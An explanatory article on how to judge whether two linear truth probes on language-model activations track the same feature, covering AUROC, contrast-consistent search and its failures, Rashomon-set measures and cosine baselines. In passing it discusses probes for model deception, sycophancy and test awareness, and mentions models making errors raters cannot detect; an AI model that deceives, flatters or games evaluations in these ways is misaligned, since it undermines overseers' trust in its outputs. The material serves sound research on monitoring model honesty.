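# How to decide whether two truth probes have found the same feature

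## What truth probes are and what "the same feature" can mean

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal state and predicts whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes to avoid relying on the model's output, which can be misleading. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one trained to earn high ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. But one search often finds several probes of about equal accuracy. One may track truth, another may track what most people believe, and a third may track the same feature as the first even though it was found in a different way. To tell these cases apart, we need to be clear about what a probe measures and what it would take for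 two probes to measure the same thing.

### From a statement to a score

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short factual statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". A language model splits a statement like this into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. It can be treated as a vector h, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Marks and Tegmark took their activations from layer 13 of LLaMA-13B, at the full stop that ends each statement.

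A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The sum s is the score, and the probe classifies a statement as true when the score exceeds a threshold. The list of weights w is the probe vector, which defines a direction in activation space. The score depends only on how far an activation lies along this direction, so moving the activation at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

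A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold, and Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that no single threshold suits probes built in different ways. They therefore use AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.9 and −1.3. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

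Reversed rankings do occur. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on affirmative statements ranked such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. These probes separated true from false negations very well but with the sign reversed, which is hard to reconcile with their tracking truth. AUROC also doesn't show which items a probe gets wrong, so two probes can both reach 0.75 while misordering different pairs.

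### Where the candidates come from

A candidate is any probe accurate enough to count as a possible truth probe. Most candidates are built from statements labelled true or false. Logistic regression adjusts the probe's weights until its scores separate the true statements from the false ones. A simpler method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones.

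Mean difference and logistic regression can give different vectors even when the model has a single truth feature. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth moves activations along one direction, and a second feature, unrelated to truth in the data, moves them along another that is not at right angles to the first. The second feature averages out of the mean difference, which therefore recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression gives a direction tilted away from the second feature, so that this feature doesn't interfere with the score. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the logistic direction is on average the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how activations spread among statements with the same label. Changing the dataset or random seed produces still more candidate vectors for the same feature.

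Other candidates come from searches without labels. The best known is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It takes a yes-no question ("Are cats mammals?") and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". From each group of activations it subtracts the group's average, so that the bare words "yes" and "no" do not dominate. It then looks for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the two versions are true, make this sum small:

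(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the right-hand term penalises uncertain outputs. Across the models they compared, Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for asking the model directly with calibrated answers. The sum doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so they scored each probe under both readings and kept the better one.

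Consistency turned out to be a weak test for truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with an identical loss. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises this result alongside other criticisms of CCS. A talk on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation, with the same title as the 2023 paper, describes an experiment in which the researchers inserted a character, Alice, into their texts. Alice is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the CCS-style probes learned Alice's opinions instead of the truth. Her opinions are as consistent as the truth because she never holds both a statement and its negation.

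### What a wrong count costs

Suppose a search on such texts returns two candidates, one for truth and one for Alice's opinion, and someone mistakes them for a single feature. That person will probably keep whichever did slightly better on a test set. If the test set has few questions about companies, the result depends on luck, and the person has chosen between two meanings without evidence. Choosing properly requires separating inputs, on which the two meanings call for different answers, and labels we have reason to trust. These are easy to get for Alice. For a pair such as "true" and "widely believed", the separating inputs are statements that most people are wrong about, and trusted labels are scarcest for those statements. Merging the two candidates hides the need for those labels.

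The opposite mistake is to treat copies as different. Suppose a team has twenty candidates that are all copies of one feature, but counts them as twenty hypotheses and wants labels to choose among them. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of candidates, so the team would need at least five labels even under ideal conditions. But copies have no separating inputs. They disagree only on statements whose scores lie near the thresholds, where noise determines the answer, so labeling those statements doesn't help the team choose. The team also exaggerates its uncertainty by reporting twenty possible meanings when there is only one.

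Duplicate probes also distort votes. If nineteen probes track Alice's opinion and one tracks the truth, a majority vote among the twenty reproduces Alice's opinion. For anyone who relies on the probe, wrongly merging two features seems more dangerous than wrongly splitting one, since wrong splitting at least shows up as extra spending on labels.

### A feature and its two vectors

So far "feature" has meant whatever a probe tracks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature more precisely, as a function that assigns a number to every input text. Its value depends only on the text, so a feature exists independently of any language model. "Is true" and "most people believe it" are different features because they assign different numbers to some texts, even if those texts rarely appear in a dataset.

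Under this definition, a probe recovers a feature over a set of texts S, to within an error ε, if its output differs from the feature's value by less than ε on every text in S. Two probes that both recover the same feature in this way therefore differ from each other by less than 2ε on every text in S. But two probes can agree on all of S and still recover different features that happen to coincide there, so any claim that two probes share a feature applies only to some range of inputs.

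*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that claims about linear representations are well defined only relative to a model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. In one example, a small change in the definition determined whether a feature looked linear. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white piece" were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

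Garg and colleagues also distinguish two vectors that people often confuse. Suppose an activation is a sum in which each feature contributes its value times a fixed vector. That fixed vector is the feature's representation vector, the direction in which activations move when the feature changes. The probe vector is the direction along which a probe reads the feature. To see why the two vectors can differ, suppose activations have two coordinates, truth adds (1, 0), and a confident tone adds (1, 1).

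| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, flat tone | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, confident tone | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| True, confident tone | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| False, flat tone | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A probe that uses truth's own representation vector, (1, 0), as its weights gives the same output for a flat true statement and a confident false one. The weights (1, −1) cancel out the tone and measure truth perfectly, even though they point 45 degrees away from truth's representation vector. A probe vector needs to be orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features, and Garg and colleagues prove that it can even be almost orthogonal to the representation vector of the feature it measures.

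The gap occurs in real models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions from the plain mean difference to a version corrected for the spread within each class. Under favourable conditions, the plain mean difference estimates the representation vector. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best reading direction had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain mean difference.

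### Three ways to be the same

Two probes have the same direction if their vectors point the same way, regardless of length. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Two probes have the same readout if they give the same answers over a stated range of inputs, apart from noise. Two directions have the same causal role if intervening on either changes the model's behaviour in the same way, through the same later computation. Intervening means either steering, which adds a multiple of a vector to the activations, or ablation, which removes the activations' component along that vector.

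A house full of thermometers shows how these can differ. One boiler heats every room, and a logger records all the thermometers once a minute, including one inside the oven. Each minute's list of readings represents an activation, "the heating is on" is the feature, and a probe is any weighted sum of the readings. The thermostat responds only to the average of the hall and kitchen readings.

During an ordinary winter, the hall and bedroom readings rise and fall together, so you can use either to tell whether the heating is on. In this sense they have the same readout. As directions they are orthogonal, because each puts all its weight on a coordinate to which the other gives no weight. Their causal roles also differ. Heating the hall thermometer with a hairdryer makes the thermostat shut off the boiler, but doing the same to the bedroom thermometer does not.

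The hall and kitchen thermometers share a causal role, because warming either one by one degree raises the thermostat's average by half a degree. But they are orthogonal, and their readings differ whenever someone cooks with the heating off.

A probe that uses the hall reading alone and one that adds a twentieth of the oven's reading have a cosine similarity of 0.999, which by most standards makes them the same direction. But on a baking day the oven is 200 degrees hotter, so the second probe's score rises by 10 degrees and wrongly indicates that the heating is on. Steering along the two directions can also have different effects. If a safety switch cuts the gas at the slightest unexpected rise in the oven reading, a small push along the second direction stops the boiler, while an equal push along the first leaves it running. Only probes with exactly the same vector, at the same layer and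 token position, are guaranteed to rank every input alike and steer alike, but in practice people find vectors that are only close.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a concept's probe and its steering vector to correspond. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that a suitable inner product, the rule that defines angles between vectors, can unify measuring a concept with a probe and changing it with a steering vector. But the theory covers only a model's last layer, and truth probes usually read earlier ones.

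Which kind of sameness matters depends on what the probe is for. Monitoring uses only a probe's scores, so two probes count as the same if they have the same readout over the inputs being monitored, even if they are orthogonal. For changing the model's behaviour, they need to have the same causal role, and a good readout is poor evidence of that. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best reading direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, at an equal side effect on unrelated text. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a direction separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones without error, but made the model fabricate more when the researchers used it to intervene.

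This split between reading and steering does not always appear. For sentiment, the best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments steered about as well as the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression read best and the mean difference steered best for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy, perhaps because of how that dataset was built. Their two measures of steering also sometimes disagreed. At one setting, steering raised sycophancy in the model's own replies to more than 9 on a ten-point scale but made the model less inclined to call a transcript sycophantic. Anyone claiming that two probes have "the same causal role" therefore needs to say how they measured behaviour.

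A claim that two probes have found the same feature also needs to state which contexts it covers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports tests of 50 concepts in four models, which found that a direction that promotes its concept in one context can suppress it in another. So two directions that have the same effect on one set of prompts may differ on another set.

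## Choosing which probes to compare

Before any comparison starts, someone has to decide how accurate a probe must be to count as a candidate. Research on equally good models offers a rule. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Such models form a Rashomon set, which Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, define in essentially this way:

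R = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε }

Here H is the kind of model being considered, L(h) is the share of cases in a dataset that model h gets wrong, h₀ is a reference model (usually the most accurate one), and ε is the tolerance. If the best probe gets 5% of statements wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, every probe that gets at most 6% wrong belongs to the set.

### Fixing the terms of admission

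For probes, H has to specify a layer and a token position. Weights fitted at layer 13 apply to different activations from weights fitted at layer 20, so the angle between them is hard to interpret. Probes from another layer can form their own Rashomon set, and we can still compare their predictions with those of the first set.

Many people divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before they fit a probe, which also changes the direction of the probe's weights. If a probe has weights (1, 1) on raw activations whose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the identical classifier has weights (1, 10) on the rescaled activations. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so a single probe looks like two probes 39 degrees apart.

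Even smaller choices can matter. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied mean-difference directions meant to show whether a language model registers that someone is testing it. Published descriptions of the method don't specify some details, such as whether to drop whitespace tokens and which newline convention to use. Noël ran 12 versions that fit the descriptions. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single factor, including the choice of model.

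The tolerance should reflect how small a difference between probes the data can detect. With 1,000 held-out statements and an error rate of 5%, sampling noise alone gives the error rate a 95% interval of about ±1.4 percentage points, so a gap of one point is no reason to exclude a probe. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in actual use.

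An activation often has more coordinates than the dataset has statements, which is rare in ordinary tabular data. A linear probe can then fit almost any set of labels without error, and some of the probes that fit the dataset will give whatever answers we like on new statements. H therefore needs to be narrower than the set of all linear probes. One workable rule is to admit only probes produced by named fitting methods with stated penalties on large weights, and to measure their errors on statements not used for fitting.

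### Counting conflicting answers

Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of how much the choice of model matters within such a set. Ambiguity is the share of inputs whose prediction at least one admitted model reverses, compared with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share that any one admitted model reverses:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

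The bracket is 1 when the two models give different answers and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum, so the reversals counted in ambiguity can come from different models, while those counted in discrepancy must all come from one model.

Here are three invented probes and ten statements, with each wrong answer in bold. Probe A is the reference.

| Statement | Label | A | B | C |
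|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | true | true | true |
| Whales are mammals. | true | true | true | true |
| Bats can see. | true | true | true | **false** |
| Lightning can strike the same place twice. | true | true | true | **false** |
| Ljubljana is in Slovenia. | true | **false** | true | true |
| Zagreb is in Japan. | false | false | false | false |
| Gold is a gas at room temperature. | false | false | false | false |
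| Seven is an even number. | false | false | false | false |
| Bratislava is in Slovenia. | false | false | **true** | false |
| Penguins are fish. | false | false | false | false |

Probes A and B each make one error, and C makes two. With zero tolerance, only A and B qualify. They disagree on Ljubljana and Bratislava, so ambiguity and discrepancy are both 20%. A tolerance of ten percentage points also admits C, which disagrees with A on bats, lightning and Ljubljana, so discrepancy rises to 30%. Ambiguity rises to 40% because B or C disagrees with A on four statements.

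Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two probes give opposite answers to a true-or-false question, exactly one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues use this to show that discrepancy is at most 2L(h₀) + ε. In the example, the limit is 2 × 10% + 10% = 30%, which probe C reaches.

Neither measure takes account of what the conflicts are about. A and B differ on two easily confused capitals, which could well be noise. C misclassifies two statements that contradict popular beliefs, which suggests it may track what people believe. Ambiguity counts both kinds of conflict equally.

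### How much real models conflict

Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on records of criminal defendants in the United States. In one dataset, COMPAS, the best linear classifier for predicting rearrest from 18 features misclassified 32.7% of the training cases. Among linear classifiers within one percentage point of that error rate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% at the same tolerance.

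To find these values, they searched for disagreement directly. For each person, they computed the most accurate linear classifier that reversed that person's prediction, then checked whether its error was within the tolerance. They also tried the more common approach of refitting the model many times with different settings, but a pool of 1,100 logistic regressions with varying penalties gave an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A pool of probes from a few methods and random seeds has the same weakness. If the probes conflict, we learn that the data allow conflict, but agreement doesn't rule out an equally accurate probe that would differ.

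Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement between models. They studied predictions of reoffending for people leaving prison in Catalonia, and collected 78 linear models whose training error was within one percentage point of the best their solver had found. The models weighted the features very differently, but two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Predictions differed mostly for people whose scores were close to the threshold.

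The 91% is an average over pairs. The figure to compare with the ambiguity that Marx and colleagues report is the share of people on whom the 78 models were not unanimous, which is about 30%. Average agreement can therefore be high even when ambiguity is considerable. Singh and Castillo also required every model to raise the predicted risk when a risk factor was present and to have similar error rates across groups. They suggest that these constraints may have reduced conflict.

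Truth probes often make fewer errors than either set of models, which leaves less room for them to disagree. If a reference probe is wrong on 5% of the test statements, and we accept other probes whose error rate is at most one percentage point higher, then any accepted probe can disagree with the reference on at most 11% of those statements. But this limit holds only for the data on which we measured the errors.

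### Near-ties and real conflicts

Both measures depend on thresholds, which can make a trivial difference look like a conflict. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, give the example of two models that assign a class the probabilities 0.49 and 0.51, which become opposite answers after thresholding. One remedy is to count a conflict only when the predicted probability changes by at least a chosen amount δ, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) does.

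Hsu and Calmon's own measure needs no such cut-off. For a single input x, they collect the probabilities that the admitted models assign to each class and measure how far these spread around a common centre:

capacity(x) = 2^C, where C = max over P of min over q of E[ KL( h(x) ‖ q ) ]

P is a set of weights on the models, q is the centre, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here in bits. The formula uses the weights that maximize the spread. Capacity is 1 when all the models assign the same probabilities. It reaches the number of classes when, for every class, some model is certain of that class.

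For true-or-false probes, capacity therefore ranges from 1 to 2. Two probes that assign 0.49 and 0.51 to "true" give a capacity of about 1.0002. With 0.1 and 0.9 it is about 1.45, and with 0.01 and 0.99 it is about 1.89. These calculations assume comparable probabilities, so raw scores from different probes need to be converted to a common scale first. Capacity helps identify the statements on which a pool of probes seriously conflicts, which are the ones worth reading.

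### Different weights, same answers

None of these measures uses a model's weights. Marx and colleagues count two classifiers as a case of predictive multiplicity only if their answers conflict, not if they rely on different features but give the same answers. One of their alternative COMPAS models gave 10.3 points for being 25 or younger, while the reference model gave 0.5, yet the two models had the same error rate and differed on fewer than 1% of predictions.

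A simple case shows why this happens. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. As *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) explains, its Rashomon set is an ellipsoid centred on the best weights w*:

(w − w*)ᵀ (XᵀX + λI) (w − w*) ≤ ε

X holds the data, one row per input, and I is the identity matrix. If the data have a total squared spread s along some direction, moving the weights a distance t in that direction raises the loss by (s + λ)t². The weights can therefore move up to √(ε / (s + λ)) before the loss exceeds the tolerance. Quadrupling the tolerance doubles this distance in every direction. If the penalty is negligible and the data's spread is 100 times smaller along one direction than along another, the weights can move 100 times as far along the first.

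Language-model activations vary little in most directions. In the data behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), activations had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimensionality below 100. Two probes can differ greatly in the thousands of remaining directions and still classify nearly every statement alike. Conflicting answers are therefore much better evidence than different weights that two probes track different things, though different weights are a reason to look further.

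### Agreement on the test, conflict elsewhere

Counting conflicts on a test set can't distinguish features that happen to coincide on that set. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification, where several models do equally well on the training and test data but behave differently on other data.

Two older experiments made the problem widely known. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On an ordinary test, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy et al. then tested the models on sentence pairs that a shallow rule gets wrong. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer"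 doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found similar behaviour in several fields. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the images. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase comes from ObjectNet covering different classes and being much harder. Pairs already disagreed on 25% of the ImageNet images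 from classes that the two collections share.

These experiments retrained whole networks, whereas training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to probing. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so each model used one variant from each cluster, and the choice varied between models. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. Performance in the two groups was only weakly related (rank correlation 0.135). Similarly, many combinations of activation coordinates rise and fall together on a given dataset.

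One reason truth probes can be underspecified is that a model usually gives the answer it represents as correct. If it answers every training question truthfully, "this answer is correct" and "this is the answer the model gives" have identical labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that probes trained in truthful contexts are underspecified in this way. In its own experiments, such probes identified the correct answer at middle layers but reversed it at later ones. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception exist.

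Training without labels constrains which feature a probe finds even less. The CCS loss, which is low when a probe's answers to a statement and its negation are consistent and confident, can be zero for any yes-or-no feature. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves this by substitution. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, chosen on any basis. Set p⁺ = h for the "yes" version of each question and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "no" version. The consistency term is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is always 0.

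The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. An experiment in the same work addresses whether training finds them. The researchers appended "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then trained CCS probes on the activations of the language model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance. They were trained from 50 random seeds, which changed only the starting weights, and a substantial number of the seeds gave probes that detected the appended word perfectly.

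A low CCS loss is therefore no reason to count a probe as a truth candidate. Accuracy on labelled statements is a better criterion, and it would have excluded the banana detectors immediately. But it can exclude a probe that tracks some other feature only if the labelled set includes statements on which that feature and truth give different answers.

### Preparing the candidates

All the probes should have the same orientation before they are compared. Reversing the sign of every weight makes a probe that scores true statements high score them low, and changes its cosine similarity with another probe from 0.98 to −0.98. Mean differences and logistic regression get their orientation from the labels, but CCS does not fix the orientation, so someone has to set it using a few labelled statements.

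Researchers should orient each probe once, on one fixed dataset. Probes trained on affirmative statements can rank negated ones in reverse, and reorienting a probe for each dataset would hide that reversal. Noël's study used |AUROC − 0.5|, the standard statistic in that field, which has the same drawback because it gives a perfectly reversed ranking the same score as a perfect one.

The data also need to be split into three parts: one for fitting the probes, one for deciding which to admit, and one for comparing them. Reusing the admission data for the comparison favours probes that were lucky on those statements, and the luck can be considerable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained 100 random seeds per probe and kept the best on validation data. It treats this selection as the main source of uncertainty about the probes' performance, because another 100 seeds would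 have produced a different best probe.

Related statements belong in the same part of the data split. If "Zagreb is in Japan" is in the fitting data and "Zagreb is in Croatia" is in the comparison data, a probe may succeed by relying on the city rather than on truth. When Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) probed for medical risk in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, they presented each patient to the model under many prompts and kept all of a patient's activations in the same part of the split.

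Finally, each probe needs refitting on resampled data, because a cosine similarity or an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much refits of the same probe vary. Suppose two candidates have a cosine similarity of 0.85. If refits of the same probe typically reach 0.99 with each other, the candidates differ by much more than sampling noise. If refits typically reach only 0.85, sampling noise alone could explain the difference.

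A clean way to get a baseline for each probe is to split the fitting data into two halves and fit both candidates on each half, which gives A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂. The baseline for A is the similarity between A₁ and A₂, and the baseline for B is the similarity between B₁ and B₂. The comparison between candidates should pair A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because probes fitted on the same half share its sampling noise and look too similar. If A and B estimate the same vector with independent noise, their expected similarity is roughly the square root of the product of the two baselines. With baselines of 0.90 and 0.80, that is √0.72, or about 0.85. The same four probes also provide a baseline for answers, which is how often refits of the same candidate agree on held-out statements after a correction for chance.

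A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the fitting data with replacement. *Molecules Meet Language*, a 2026 study of chemical properties in a neural network, refitted each probe on 100 bootstrap samples, and for nearly every property the median cosine similarity to the original direction was close to 1. Bootstrap samples overlap heavily, so they give a stricter yardstick than separate halves do. The study also warns that a stable direction may still depend on a confounding property. For example, a probe for Alice's opinion could be as stable as a probe for truth.

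The hardest decision is what to resample. In Noël's experiments, directions fitted on two separate halves of the items, with the prompt wording fixed, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions for the same concept fitted with different wordings had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two candidates with a similarity of 0.4 are therefore plainly different compared with fits on different items, but no further apart than fits of the same concept with different wordings.

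The second yardstick, which is based on rewording, justifies calling such candidates copies only if every wording led to the same feature, and that is still in dispute. The low figure may mean that different wordings led to different features. Noël also found that directions built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, which suggests that surface features of the text account for much of those scores. It is better to report both figures, use the one from resampled statements to judge whether two vectors differ by more than noise, and compare the probes' outputs on new inputs to judge whether they track the same feature.

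## Comparing the directions of two probes

The usual way to compare two linear probes is to measure the angle between their probe vectors. For probe vectors w and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(w, v) = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where the length ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Because the formula divides by the lengths, doubling every weight of a probe doesn't change its similarity to other probes. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and a cosine of 0.5 to an angle of 60 degrees.

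### How much similarity arises by chance

Two arrows drawn at random on a sheet of paper often point in similar directions, but this becomes rare as the number of dimensions grows. Take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Rotating both together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until the first is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle is then the first coordinate of the second vector. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

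The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.036. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and uses three standard deviations, about 0.108, as its threshold for significance. In 8,192 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.011, so a cosine of 0.1 between two probes is about nine standard deviations above chance.

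Such a result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely, which isn't true of fitted probes. A mean-difference probe is a combination of activations, so it tends to point where activations vary most. The activations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had an effective dimensionality below 100, and random vectors confined to 100 equally important directions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1. By that standard, two probes that track unrelated things could easily have a cosine of 0.1.

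Refitting the probes to shuffled labels gives a better baseline. We keep the activations, the fitting method and the penalty on large weights, but assign the labels "true" and "false" at random. We then fit both probes, record their cosine, and repeat a few hundred times with new labels. If both probes use the same statements, each needs its own shuffle, since otherwise they would learn the same random labels. These cosines show how similar two probes become when they share a method and a kind of data but have learned nothing about truth. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses probes trained on permuted labels as a baseline when testing whether the directions between pairs of words align with the weights of probes trained on such pairs. It also computes the directions and the weights from separate halves of the data, because shared examples could make them look aligned.

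A steering experiment shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In one model, a direction fitted to identify that option did so very well, and intervening along it had the largest effect in the study. The effect clearly exceeded that of a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it. The study measured changes in the model's behaviour rather than cosines, but the same problem affects cosines because the data and the fitting procedure make some directions more likely whatever the labels are.

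Shuffling can also leave behind part of what it should remove. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering direction with several kinds of random direction, including one built from the real pairs of texts with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random. It warns that these directions need not be geometrically unrelated to the real one. To see why, suppose a dataset has n pairs of a true and a false statement, and the activations in pair i differ by m + rᵢ. Here m is the difference that all pairs share, and rᵢ is peculiar to the pair. If each sign εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, the average becomes

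(average of εᵢ) × m + (average of εᵢrᵢ)

Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so collecting more pairs doesn't make the leftover m smaller relative to the other term. If m is as long as a typical rᵢ and the signs average one standard deviation above zero, the shuffled direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with the real one, or −0.71 if they average one standard deviation below zero. The baseline can then be so wide that a genuine resemblance falls within it. Flipping exactly half of the pairs avoids the problem for mean differences, because the signs then average zero and m cancels.

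Shuffling the labels doesn't always leave directions that are similar to the real ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits directions that predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. When it flipped each label with probability one half, the refitted directions had cosines of 0.004 and −0.011 with the real ones on its two datasets, and their accuracy fell to chance. On one dataset the length of the weight vector hardly changed, from 1.136 to 1.124. A probe that has learned nothing can therefore have weights about as large as those of a good one, so accuracy is a better check than weight length that shuffling has worked.

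A cosine above the shuffled baseline shows that the two probes share something, which could be the topic of the statements or a habit of wording. It doesn't show that they estimate the same vector. The cosine between refits of the same probe indicates how high the value should be if they do. Suppose the shuffled cosines range up to 0.15, refits reach 0.95, and the two probes have a cosine of 0.4. Their vectors are then related but distinct, and the probes could still be reading either one feature or two.

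### Orthogonal copies

Two probes can be orthogonal and still give nearly identical answers. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and each holds the truth of the statement plus its own noise:

h₁ = t + e₁
h₂ = t + e₂

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates, t + e₁ and t + e₂, where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate, and one with weights (0, 1) reads only the second. The cosine between their weight vectors is 0. But if true and false statements are equally common, the covariance of the probes' scores is 1 and each score has a variance of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so the correlation between the scores is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Both probes classify practically every statement correctly, because an error would require noise of ten standard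 deviations.

This is an example of redundant encoding, in which one feature can be read from an activation along more than one direction. Any split of the weight between the two coordinates also gives an accurate probe, so a slightly different penalty or sample could change the fitted vector a lot without changing the probe's classifications much.

Something similar happens in real models, though less cleanly. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* learned one direction from each of two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the two directions had a cosine of 0.033, only about two standard deviations above zero even by the lenient baseline for random vectors. But the scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.610, so anyone who looked only at the angle would have wrongly concluded that the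 scores were unrelated.

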